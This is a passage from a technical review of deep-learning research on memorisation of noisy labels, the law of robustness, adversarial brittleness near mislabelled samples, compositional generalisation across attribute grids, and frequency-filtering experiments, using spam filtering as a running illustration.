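Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR10 a random label from the ten classes and trained standard image networks on them with unchanged settings. One network with about 1.65 million parameters fitted all the random labels, but its accuracy on new photographs was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on its training set, but its accuracy on new photographs was 85.75%. Training accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish a network that has found a pattern from one that has memorised its samples, that is, fitted them one by one without using anything they have in common.

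On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network also fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. Networks could also fit images made of random pixels, and began to do so sooner than with randomly labelled photographs, perhaps because random images lie further apart. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks learned the pattern that remained and memorised the rest. They still fitted the whole training set, but their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

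Common remedies for overfitting did not prevent networks from fitting random labels. Weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and random cropping of the training images together raised accuracy on new photographs from 85.75% to 89.05% when the labels were true. But the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of its random labels with such remedies. However, AlexNet, an older design, failed to fit random labels under weight decay.

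Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ samples with $d$ coordinates each. For CIFAR10 that is about 103,000 parameters, far fewer than most image networks have. The VC dimension of such a family is at least $n$, so guarantees based on it require more samples than the developer has. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that useful guarantees must also account for the data, the training method or the size of the parameters.

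### Shared patterns come first

A network that can memorise everything does not necessarily memorise real data. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a network 100 times, each time from a different random starting point and for a single pass over the data. With real data, the network classified many samples correctly nearly every time and others wrongly nearly every time. With random data, samples differed much less in how often they were classified correctly. One would expect this if the network first learns patterns that fit some real samples better than others.

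In another experiment they randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then declined as it fitted the noise. They also measured the share of held-out images for which a change of at most 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, altered the network's prediction. This share rose sharply as the network went from learning the real pattern to fitting the noise. It also rose during training on clean data, so longer training explains part of the increase, but it was higher for noisier datasets.

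Arpit and colleagues found that some remedies specifically slow down memorisation. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each training step, was the most effective. It made networks fit random labels less well, with little loss of accuracy on real data. Zhang and colleagues had shown that networks can reach good standard accuracy without such remedies, but the remedies may still help when some labels are wrong.

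Training on random labels can also teach a network something useful. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks were trained first on random labels and then on new images with real labels. The first stage sometimes helped the second, but in other settings it hurt because the later layers had become too specialised.

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, found a related effect in convolution kernels. They broke small image patches into standard components $u_i$, which range from slow changes in brightness to fine detail, and measured how strongly the $K$ first-layer kernels $w_k$ respond to each:

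$$e_i^2=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k^\top u_i)^2.$$

The resulting frequency profiles were nearly the same under true and random labels, with correlations of 0.90 on CIFAR10, 0.91 on CIFAR100 and 0.96 on CelebA, a collection of faces. Neither profile resembled that of the untrained kernels.

For a simplified linear network, Chowers and Weiss derived the profile after $t$ training steps of size $s$:

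$$e_i \;\propto\; \frac{1-(1-s\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of component $i$ in the training patches. The labels do not appear in this formula, because even true labels have almost no correlation with single components of small patches. Early in training the kernels respond most to components that are strong in the images. With more steps they respond relatively more to weak ones, which removes some of the similarity between neighbouring pixels. The formula also fitted the profiles of ordinary nonlinear networks well. Deep networks performed about equally well when Chowers and Weiss froze the first-layer kernels at their random starting values. Orderly kernels are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a meaningful rule, which limits what measures of kernel quality can show.

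### The law of robustness

Arpit and colleagues observed that networks became more sensitive while fitting noise. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke proved that some sensitivity is unavoidable unless the model is very large.

Suppose that the labels are $+1$ and $-1$ and that chance has flipped 10% of them. The best possible prediction for an input is then its average label, either $+0.8$ or $-0.8$, and even this prediction has a mean squared error of 0.36. This unavoidable error is the noise level $\sigma^2$. A model whose training error is lower than $\sigma^2$ must have fitted some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, with high probability, every model $f$ in a family with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ samples of dimension $d$ to an error of at most $\sigma^2-\epsilon$ satisfies

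$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the Lipschitz constant and the symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

The theorem has three main assumptions. The labels must contain some noise, since otherwise a small model might fit them all with a smooth and correct rule. A small change in the parameters must change the model's output only slightly, and the parameters must not be enormous. Finally, the inputs must satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that any smooth function of them stays close to its average almost everywhere. For a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ and some constant $c$, the condition is

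$$\Pr\big[|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big]\;\le\;2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}.$$

Suitably scaled normal distributions and uniform distributions over a sphere satisfy this condition, and the theorem also allows mixtures of a limited number of such distributions. Nobody knows how well real photographs or messages satisfy it.

The proof starts with one function $f$, chosen before the data are drawn. Random labels are about half $+1$ and half $-1$, so to fit them all, $f$ must take each value on about half of the inputs. Isoperimetry keeps a smooth function close to its average, so at least one of these values has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. Since $f$ must take this unlikely value on about $n/2$ independent inputs, its chance of fitting all the labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants in the exponent.

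A family of $N$ such functions gets $N$ chances, so the probability that any of them fits is at most $N e^{-nd/L^2}$. This is tiny unless $\log N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. A family with $p$ parameters behaves like a finite family with $\log N$ of order $p$, up to logarithmic factors. Fitting the noise therefore requires

$$p\;\gtrsim\;\frac{nd}{L^2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad L\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

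For a dataset the size of CIFAR10, with $n=50{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$, and a model with 10 million parameters, the bound is $\sqrt{15.36}$, or about 4, ignoring constants and the factor $\epsilon/\sigma$. The bound doubles if the model fits four times as many equally noisy samples below the noise level.

| Samples $n$ | Parameters $p$ | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ | $\sqrt{n/p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10 million | 3.9 | 0.07 |
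| 200,000 | 10 million | 7.8 | 0.14 |
| 200,000 | 40 million | 3.9 | 0.07 |

When the Lipschitz constant doubles, a change to the input half as large may be enough to alter the answer. The model would need about 154 million parameters to bring the bound down to 1 for the original dataset.

The bound is close to the best possible. With $n(d+1)$ parameters, a model can store every sample and place a smooth bump of the right height around each one. If the samples are well separated, this fits all the labels with a slope bounded by a constant. But the bound only sets a minimum, so a large model may still be rough. It also concerns the steepest point in the input space, so a model can satisfy it and still be flat around most inputs.

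The right value of $d$ is uncertain too. Bubeck and Sellke suggest using an effective dimension, similar to the intrinsic dimension discussed earlier, and cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. With $d=40$, the bound in the first row of the table would be 0.45, which is too low to be informative because a function that takes the values $+1$ and $-1$ at two inputs one unit apart already has a slope of 2 between them. In a calculation they call highly speculative, they use a larger effective dimension and estimate that a robust ImageNet model would need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, compared with $10^8$ to $10^9$ in the robustly trained networks of the time.

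### Weaker assumptions and other kinds of model

Wu and colleagues dropped the isoperimetry assumption and proved a minimum Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. The factor $\sqrt d$ disappears because, without isoperimetry, smooth functions need not stay as close to their average. As the last column of the table shows, this weaker bound is too small to matter in practice for a model with many more parameters than samples. It still doubles when the number of samples quadruples with the number of parameters fixed.

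They also proved a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ that holds for any number of parameters. As samples fill the input space, those with conflicting labels end up close together, and any function that fits both must be steep. In two dimensions, quadrupling the samples doubles this bound. With 3,072 dimensions, $50{,}000^{1/d}$ is about 1.004, and no realistic amount of data would change it much. Wu and colleagues suggest that a developer with very many samples for the dimension might discard some. Since the theorem covers only models that fit the noise, the developer could instead keep the data and correct labels or stop training earlier.

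*A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the law from squared error to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on parameter size for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLU. For $m$ units, the bound is of order $\sqrt{n/m}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with huge parameters that violate the law, so the limit can't be dropped in general.

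A classifier's final answer jumps from one class to another, so it has no useful Lipschitz constant, and that of the underlying score depends on the score's scale. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore used the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer changes. For finite families of classifiers that satisfy some regularity conditions, they proved that fitting the training data clearly better than the best achievable error limits this distance to about

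$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

as long as $d$ is large. Here $p$ is the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which plays the role of a parameter count. In the CIFAR10 example, leaving out $\epsilon$ and constants, the limit falls from about 0.26 to 0.13 when $n$ quadruples. This result concerns typical inputs and not just the steepest place. For ordinary networks, whose parameters vary continuously, von Berg and colleagues proved a similar limit on the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant.

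They also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR10 to at least 99% training accuracy. Wider networks had larger average distances to the boundary and higher test accuracy. This fits the predicted benefit of size, but the experiment did not vary label noise, so it doesn't test that part of the law.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connected the law to robust test error. For a model with Lipschitz constant $L$, training error $\hat R$ and permitted changes of length $\rho$, they proved that

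$$\text{robust test error}-\text{robust training error}\;\ge\;\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho\big)^2,$$

with all errors measured as mean squared errors. The argument is short. A change of length $\rho$ can move the output by at most $L\rho$, which limits the robust training error to the squared term. On new data, no model can have an error below $\sigma^2$. With 10% of labels flipped, an exact fit, $L=4$ and $\rho=0.1$, the gap is at least $0.36-0.16=0.20$.

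A smooth model that has fitted noise can therefore look much more robust on its training data than on new data. But the inequality does not show that the adversary causes this gap, because the guaranteed gap is largest when $\rho=0$ and part of it comes from wrong test labels, which no model could predict.

### Adversarial examples near mislabelled samples

The law of robustness shows that a model which fits noise must be steep somewhere. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) give a more direct argument about where the errors are. If a classifier fits a mislabelled training sample exactly, it gives the wrong answer at that point. An adversary can then turn any new input of the same true class that lies close enough into an adversarial example by moving it to that point. This is possible even if the classifier is right everywhere else and its error on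 unperturbed inputs is almost zero.

Their theorem makes this precise. Suppose that $k$ small balls of radius $\rho$ contain a share $c_1$ of all inputs, that each ball has a probability of at least $c_2/k$, and that all inputs in a ball belong to one class. Chance flips each label with probability $q$. The probability that none of the $n$ training samples is a mislabelled one from a given ball is at most $e^{-nqc_2/k}$. Once

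$$n\;\ge\;\frac{k}{q\,c_2}\log\frac{k}{\delta},$$

every ball contains a mislabelled sample with probability at least $1-\delta$. Two points in the same ball are at most $2\rho$ apart, so an adversary who can make changes of that size defeats any exact-fitting classifier on at least a share $c_1$ of inputs.

Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on artificial images, made by adding random noise to one picture of a 0 and one of a 1. They flipped some labels and trained a network on 4,000 samples. When the noise was very weak, the images were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and both standard and robust error stayed low. With more varied images, the network could tell the mislabelled ones apart and memorise them. In some of these cases, robust error rose sharply while standard error stayed near zero. Most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled samples in the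 network's internal representation, as the theorem predicts. There were far fewer adversarial examples early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

Robust error also rose much faster than standard error on the full MNIST dataset. In the conference version, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021) found the same on CIFAR10 with three network designs. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows theoretically that fitting noise can make robust error grow very large even when the true rule is robust.

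Adversarial training partly avoids the problem. The experimenters gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images, or about 9,000 images. An ordinary network fitted all of these labels. An adversarially trained network got 997 training images wrong, 994 of which had random labels, so it still fitted most of the random labels.

The method also tends to misfit correctly labelled samples that are unlike the rest of their class. A network can't easily distinguish an unusual cat from a dog mislabelled as a cat, and ignoring both lowers standard accuracy on other unusual cats. On CIFAR10, stronger adversarial training reduced training accuracy from 99.98% to 86.03% and test accuracy from 95.25% to 81.62%. Developers who want diverse data therefore have a reason to collect several samples of each rare kind, so that the samples form a pattern of their own.

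Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the condition about balls. They proved that, with enough noisy samples from any bounded region, every classifier that fits them exactly has a robust error of at least one quarter. However, the number of samples required can grow exponentially with the dimension. For MNIST, a rough calculation gives more than $10^{784}$, while real networks show the effect with 50,000. No general theorem can reduce the requirement much, because for some data a classifier can fit exponentially many noisy samples and remain robust by confining each error to a minute region around the mislabelled point. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that networks spread each error over a wider region, but they proved this only for an artificial example.

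The kind of label error also matters. They trained networks on CIFAR10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong, and on labels with the same share of uniformly random errors. The network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels, while random errors did more harm. Human mistakes were more common on unusual images, which have few neighbours for an adversary to exploit. Experiments with random label noise may therefore exaggerate the damage from ordinary annotation mistakes. Label noise also cannot be the only cause of brittleness, since Sanyal and colleagues found that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust.

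### When more samples help and when they hurt

Robustness requires more samples in the Gaussian model, but under the law of robustness, more samples make a model of fixed size rougher. The results are compatible because their settings differ. The Gaussian model has noisy inputs but correct labels, and its robust classifier averages the samples. The law applies when the model fits noisy labels more closely than any true rule could.

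A simple example shows both effects. Suppose inputs fall into 100 equally common clusters that are far apart, each containing a single class. An adversary can move an input anywhere within its cluster. A random 1% of the training labels are flipped. One learner gives each cluster the majority label of its samples, and another fits every sample exactly.

| Training samples | Clusters with no sample | Clusters with a mislabelled sample |
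|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | almost none | 63% |
| 100,000 | almost none | over 99.9% |

The majority learner has to guess in clusters it has never seen, so its robust error falls as the number of samples increases and is close to zero from 1,000 samples onwards. The exact learner also benefits at first from seeing more clusters. But an adversary can defeat it in every cluster that contains a mislabelled sample, and with 100,000 samples nearly every cluster contains one. Its standard error can still be close to zero if it errs only at the mislabelled points.

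Arpit and colleagues saw a similar difference in training time. Enlarging a dataset lengthened training much more when the data contained noise, because new clean samples mostly repeat patterns the network has already learned, while it must memorise each noisy sample separately.

A developer who quadruples a spam dataset with cheap, error-prone labels could therefore get a more robust filter or a more brittle one. Much depends on whether training stops before the filter fits the errors, an option Bubeck and Sellke also mention. A larger model lowers the minimum roughness in their law, but if it fits every label exactly, it will still misclassify the mislabelled messages.

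## Experiments that vary the mix of examples and hold their number fixed

In the results so far, robustness depended on the number of samples and how many of their labels were wrong. To test whether the variety of the samples also matters, an experimenter has to change the variety while keeping the number of samples fixed. The clearest experiments of this type use pictures that differ in two known attributes, such as the model of a car and the camera angle.

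### The combination grid

The experimenter sorts the pictures into a grid, with one row for each car model and one column for each viewpoint. One cell in each row and column is for testing, and networks train on some or all of the others:

| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | View 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | test | training | training | unused |
| Car B | unused | test | training | training |
| Car C | training | unused | test | training |
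| Car D | training | training | unused | test |

Every car and every viewpoint appears in the training data, so a test picture is new only in how it combines the two. Accuracy on the test pictures is a kind of out-of-distribution accuracy.

Suppose there are 1,200 training pictures, with 150 in each of the eight training cells above. A more diverse training set would also use the four unused cells, with 100 pictures in each of the twelve. If a network trained on the second set does better on the test cells, the number of pictures can't be the reason, because the total is the same and each of the original eight cells has fewer pictures.

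One reason to expect an improvement is that the extra cells weaken a shortcut. With eight cells, each viewpoint occurs with only two of the four cars, so a network can use the viewpoint to rule out the other two. This helps on the training cells but fails on the test cells, where the correct answer is one of the cars ruled out. With twelve cells, the viewpoint rules out only one car, so the shortcut is less useful in training, although it would still give the wrong answer on every test cell.

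### More combinations, same number of images

This design goes back to Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*. They used four main datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Grid | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLab | Photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable | 6 × 6 | 70,000 |
| Biased-Cars | Realistic computer-generated street scenes | 5 × 5 | 3,400 |
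| MNIST-Position | Handwritten digits in nine positions | 9 × 9 | 54,000 |
| MNIST-Scale | Handwritten digits in nine sizes | 9 × 9 | 54,000 |

Each network had to classify both the object and its viewpoint (for the digits, the position or size). Madan and colleagues scored each network by the geometric mean of its two accuracies, so 90% on one task and 40% on the other would give a score of 60%.

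On all four datasets, networks trained on more combinations did substantially better on unseen combinations but somewhat worse on new pictures of the combinations they had trained on. This fits the earlier argument about density and coverage. A developer who tested only on familiar combinations would have picked the least diverse training set.

Adding cells might help only because some of the new viewpoints are close to those in the test cells. To check this, Madan and colleagues started with the most similar viewpoints and then added increasingly distant ones, and accuracy on the unseen combinations still rose.

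They had set the size of each dataset by adding images until accuracy on unseen combinations stopped improving. More images of the same kind would therefore have helped little in the main comparison, which does not show how much diversity helps when images are scarce. On a smaller dataset, with 1,700 training photographs and an 8 × 8 grid, more combinations still helped, but accuracy was low throughout.

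### Separate networks for separate tasks

Madan and colleagues also compared a shared network, which uses the same convolutional layers for both tasks, with two separate networks that each learn one task. The separate networks did much better on unseen combinations, where networks that shared only some layers fell in between. The shared network did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations.

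A pair of narrow separate networks beat a widened shared network with eight times as many units, so extra units don't explain the advantage of separate networks. Separate networks also did better with other network designs and when the shared network learned one task before the other.

Madan and colleagues suggest that separate networks do better because their units specialise. A unit useful for recognising a car should respond strongly to that car and weakly to others (*selectivity*), and its response to the car should stay the same from every viewpoint (*invariance*). To measure this, they averaged a unit's responses within each cell of an $N\times N$ grid and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. Let $a_{ij}$ be the result for category $i$ and viewpoint $j$, and let $i^*$ be the category with the highest average response. With $\hat a$ for that average and $\bar a$ for the average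 over all other categories, the scores are

$$S_c=\frac{\hat a-\bar a}{\hat a+\bar a},\qquad I_v=1-\Big(\max_j a_{i^*j}-\min_j a_{i^*j}\Big),\qquad \Gamma=\sqrt{S_c\,I_v}.$$

$S_c$ is the selectivity for category, $I_v$ the invariance to viewpoint, and $\Gamma$ the specialisation score. Swapping rows and columns gives the selectivity for viewpoint, $S_v$, and the invariance to category, $I_c$. If $S_v$ is at least as large as $S_c$, the unit counts as a viewpoint unit and its specialisation is $\sqrt{S_v I_c}$.

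Here is a grid for an invented unit:

| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Car B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Car C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The unit responds most to car A, with an average response of 0.9, compared with 0.15 for the other cars. Its selectivity is $0.75/1.05\approx0.71$ and its invariance is $1-0.2=0.8$. Its selectivity for viewpoint is only 0.18, so it is a category unit. Its specialisation score is about 0.76.

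If the unit's response to car A from view 3 were 0.2 instead of 0.8, selectivity would fall only slightly, to 0.65, but invariance would fall to 0.2 and specialisation to 0.36. A network that relied on this unit could easily miss car A from view 3.

In the last convolutional layer, the median specialisation score rose with the number of training combinations and was higher in separate networks than in shared ones. On Biased-Cars, most of the difference came from invariance. In shared networks, about half the units became category units and half viewpoint units, but they specialised less strongly than those in separate networks. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that these results are correlations. They did not alter the units' specialisation directly to test whether this changed accuracy on unseen combinations.

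### More values, more combinations or more images

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) describes the grid by the number of values each attribute can take, $n$, and the number of training combinations each value appears in, $k$. A network therefore trains on $nk$ combinations and has to handle $n(n-k)$ unseen ones. With ten digits, ten colours and $k=4$, it trains on 40 combinations and has to handle the other 60.

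Even on simple grids with $n=3$ and $k=2$, accuracy at recognising coloured digits fell by about 78% on unseen combinations, although networks were almost perfect on the combinations they had seen. The shortcut described above is one possible explanation, because a network that has seen only two of the three digits in red may never predict the third for a red picture. In every dataset, however, accuracy fell much less for at least one attribute, for example by 3% for the orientation of abstract shapes and by 17% for the colour of objects.

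Training on more combinations greatly improved accuracy on unseen ones. With 60,000 training images of coloured digits, this accuracy rose from 66.0% when each digit appeared in four of the ten colours to 95.1% when it appeared in eight. A transformer, a different type of network, improved similarly, from 71.0% to 94.5%. Adding more values for each attribute also helped, even with $k$ fixed, which meant that the network saw a smaller share of the grid.

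More images of the same kind helped little. Uselis and colleagues enlarged the training sets up to fourfold, and accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. But they ran this test with $n=3$ and $k=1$, so each colour appeared with exactly one shape. If "red" and "circle" always occur together, a network can't learn which of the two a label refers to, however many images it sees. The result is close to inevitable and can't show how much additional images help when the attributes are only partly correlated. A further test partly fills this gap. It used real photographs of objects with $k=2$, and more images again brought no benefit.

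Uselis and colleagues also chose the point in training at which each network did best on the test combinations, to see what networks can achieve under favourable conditions. A developer can't do this for inputs that have not yet appeared, so the accuracies are probably higher than they would be in practice. This affects the comparisons less, because networks trained on data with little diversity had the same advantage.

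### Three phases of feature learning

To find out why diversity helps, Uselis and colleagues examined the networks' *representations*. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes from a picture just before the final classification step. They asked whether a simple classifier could read each attribute from this list after training on examples of every combination, including those the network had never seen. Depending on the share of combinations used to train the network, they found three phases:

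| Share of combinations seen | Attributes readable from the representation | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Poorly (under 80%) | About the same as guessing |
| About 25–75% | Almost perfectly | 60–80% |
| Above about 75% | Almost perfectly | Over 90% on most datasets |

The phases describe networks trained on different data, and not successive stages in the training of one network. In the middle phase, the representation contains the right information, but the network's own classification step misreads it for new combinations. What changes in the last phase is how the network arranges the information. The representation of a red triangle becomes close to the sum of a fixed vector for "red" and a fixed vector for "triangle":

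$$f(\text{red triangle})\approx u_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{triangle}}.$$

Uselis and colleagues call such a representation *linearly factored*. They measured how well sums of this kind fit the actual representations with

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_x\lVert f(x)-(u_x+v_x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x\lVert f(x)-\bar f\rVert^2},$$

where $u_x$ and $v_x$ are the vectors for the two attributes of picture $x$ and $\bar f$ is the average representation. A perfect fit gives 1. In the last phase, $R^2$ was above 0.8, and the vectors for the two attributes were nearly at right angles to each other.

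### Why two combinations per value can be enough

If a representation is exactly linearly factored, a few combinations determine all the others. Take three colours and three shapes, with two combinations for each value: red circle, red square, green square, green triangle, blue triangle and blue circle. A red triangle is missing, but

$$f(\text{red triangle})=f(\text{red square})-f(\text{green square})+f(\text{green triangle}),$$

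because the vectors for "square" and "green" cancel. The six known combinations form a closed chain in which neighbours share a colour or a shape, so the same method works for every missing combination. It also works for longer chains: with ten values per attribute, 20 combinations determine the other 80. With only one combination per value there is no chain, and nothing separates the vector for "red" from the vector for "circle".

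The formal proof treats the known combinations as $2n$ equations for $2n$ unknown vectors. One of these equations follows from the others, because adding the same vector to every colour and subtracting it from every shape leaves all the sums unchanged. Uselis and colleagues separately prove that the vectors for each attribute sum to zero once the overall average is subtracted, which makes the solution unique. They also assume that colours and shapes occupy independent directions, so that a linear classifier can identify the colour without interference from the shape. This assumption fails if there are too many colours and shapes for the number of dimensions in the representation.

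The theorem assumes a representation that is already linearly factored, and in the experiments networks developed one only after training on more than about three-quarters of the combinations. It therefore does not show that two combinations per value are enough to train a network. The theorem is more useful to a developer who starts from a network already trained on varied data.

### Pretrained models

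Uselis and colleagues therefore tested two widely used families of pretrained image models: DINO, which learns from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. They computed the attribute vectors from two combinations per value and used them to classify the unseen combinations. On every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one attribute, but no model was perfect. CLIP did best on colour, and the newer DINO model did best on shape, size and orientation.

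They also trained small classifiers on the models' representations, using different shares of the combinations. The following are the accuracies on unseen combinations of abstract shapes and colours, for classifiers with two hidden layers:

| Pretrained model | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
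| DINO, large transformer | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| CLIP, large transformer | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |

All these pretrained models did better overall in this study than a network trained from scratch, but they still benefited from diversity in the developer's own data. Each improved by at least 20 points as the share of combinations rose.

By contrast, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, found that pretrained models generally did worse on new combinations than models trained from scratch. They used models pretrained on ImageNet and retrained them on the new task, while Uselis and colleagues left the pretrained representations unchanged and included models trained on much larger datasets. The results may differ because retraining damaged useful structure in the representations, but neither study tested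 this explanation.

### Later replications and a counterexample

The most direct replication of the effect of diversity is by Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Dittadi is an author of both this paper and the one by Uselis and colleagues). Models had to answer questions about computer-generated scenes with several objects. Every training set had 40,000 images, but the number of different objects in them varied. The accuracies below are for the larger question-answering model with DINOv2 representations, on scenes made only of unseen objects:

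| Type of scene | Most diverse training set | Medium | Least diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 85.4% | 70.3% | 55.4% |
| Super-CLEVR | 68.1% | 63.0% | 51.7% |
| MOVi-C | 60.0% | 56.0% | 54.0% |

Accuracy on familiar objects moved in the opposite direction, as it did in the work of Madan and colleagues. Kapl and colleagues also gave one model a perfect description of each scene instead of the image. After training on the least diverse CLEVRTex data, this model still scored below 80% on unseen objects, so errors in reading the image were not the only problem.

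The experiments also varied the number of images, so diversity and quantity can be compared directly. Nearly all models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the most diverse set as with 40,000 from the medium one. But the advantage disappeared with small samples. On MOVi-C, diversity made little difference up to about 8,000 images. A developer with very few samples may therefore gain little from spreading them over more combinations.

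Separate networks also kept their advantage when Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets. They chose among the models using only familiar combinations, which avoids the favourable selection in the study by Uselis and colleagues. Separate networks beat the best shared design by an average of 21.38% on new combinations. Giving each attribute its own first layer and sharing the rest of the network achieved much of this advantage while adding at most 16% to the number of parameters. On one dataset, this raised accuracy from 24.7% to 54.3%, about the same as with fully separate networks.

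Their experiments also show that, with the number of training images and combinations fixed, models usually did better when a test combination shared more attributes with its closest training combination. Classifiers trained on two datasets with the same number of combinations can therefore perform differently on the same new input.

Studies of image generators have found similar results. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that, with the number of training images fixed, covering more combinations helped more than adding samples to each one. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that accuracy on unseen combinations fell as more combinations were missing from training, and that larger datasets compensated only slightly.

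Adding training data is not always as ineffective as it was in the picture experiments with three values per attribute. *-CFQ* (2020) studied a language task with controlled combinations, in which more data kept reducing errors on new combinations, although no amount tested solved the problem.

### From picture grids to learned filters

A spam filter's developer could use the same idea. If all the parcel scams in her data are formal and all the lottery scams are chatty, she could replace some of them with chatty parcel scams and formal lottery scams, keeping the total the same. But she would have to know which attributes matter. The experimenters knew because they had built or chosen their datasets around a small number of labelled attributes. Real messages vary in many more ways. Six attributes with ten values each give a million combinations, and no developer could cover three-quarters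 of them. Even in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, Uselis and colleagues found that most pairs of nouns and adjectives never occur together.

New spam may also contain new elements, not just new combinations of familiar ones. When Camposampiero and colleagues tested attribute values that were missing from training altogether, none of their models generalised properly. The grid experiments therefore give no reason to expect that a better mix of old messages would be enough to catch a type of scam that shares little with earlier ones.

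None of these experiments involved an adversary. They measured average accuracy over unseen combinations, whereas a spammer can try many combinations and keep using the one that gets through. A filter with 95% average accuracy on new combinations could still fail on nearly every message in one of them. The spammer can also make small changes within a familiar combination, and the experiments did not test whether diversity protects against those changes. The comparison by Hesse and colleagues gives little reason to assume it does.

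## Experiments that add random variation or change the patterns in the inputs

The grid experiments changed which pictures a network trained on, but experimenters can also alter the pictures themselves. If they remove or reverse a pattern while keeping the object recognisable, a fall in accuracy suggests that the network depended on that pattern. Varying the pattern at random during training may make the network depend on it less.

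### Removing frequencies from pictures

Any digital picture is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves describe slow changes in brightness, and high-frequency waves describe edges and fine texture. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, used this to test whether image networks rely on details that people hardly need. They computed the strength of every wave in a picture $X$ (its Fourier transform, $\mathcal F(X)$), multiplied it by a mask $M$ of zeros and ones, and converted the result back into a picture:

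$$X'=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(\mathcal F(X)\circ M\big).$$

This edit is called Fourier filtering and is unrelated to learned filters. Jo and Bengio made two altered versions of each dataset. The low-frequency version kept only the waves below a cut-off frequency. For the random-mask version, they deleted each wave with a probability of 10%, using the same random mask for every picture. The objects remained easy to recognise, although Jo and Bengio supported this with sample pictures rather than measurements of human accuracy.

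They then trained networks on each version and tested them on all three. These are the error rates of a 200-layer network on CIFAR10:

| Training pictures | Tested on originals | Tested on low-frequency version | Tested on random-mask version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-frequency version | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random-mask version | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

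The network trained on the original pictures made more than four times as many errors when the fine detail was removed. A network trained without that detail had an error of only 7.1% on the same pictures, so the detail was hardly necessary. A 92-layer network had similar gaps, so extra layers made little difference. The effect was smaller on the SVHN house numbers, where error rose from 1.9% to 8.3%.

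Although the mask was chosen at random, it removed the same waves from every training picture in that version, so it gave the dataset a regularity rather than random variation. The network trained on this version did worst of all on the low-frequency pictures. A network trained on all three versions had an error close to the best result on every test set. Jo and Bengio still doubted that this network had learned a more abstract idea of the objects, and thought another alteration might produce a new gap in performance.

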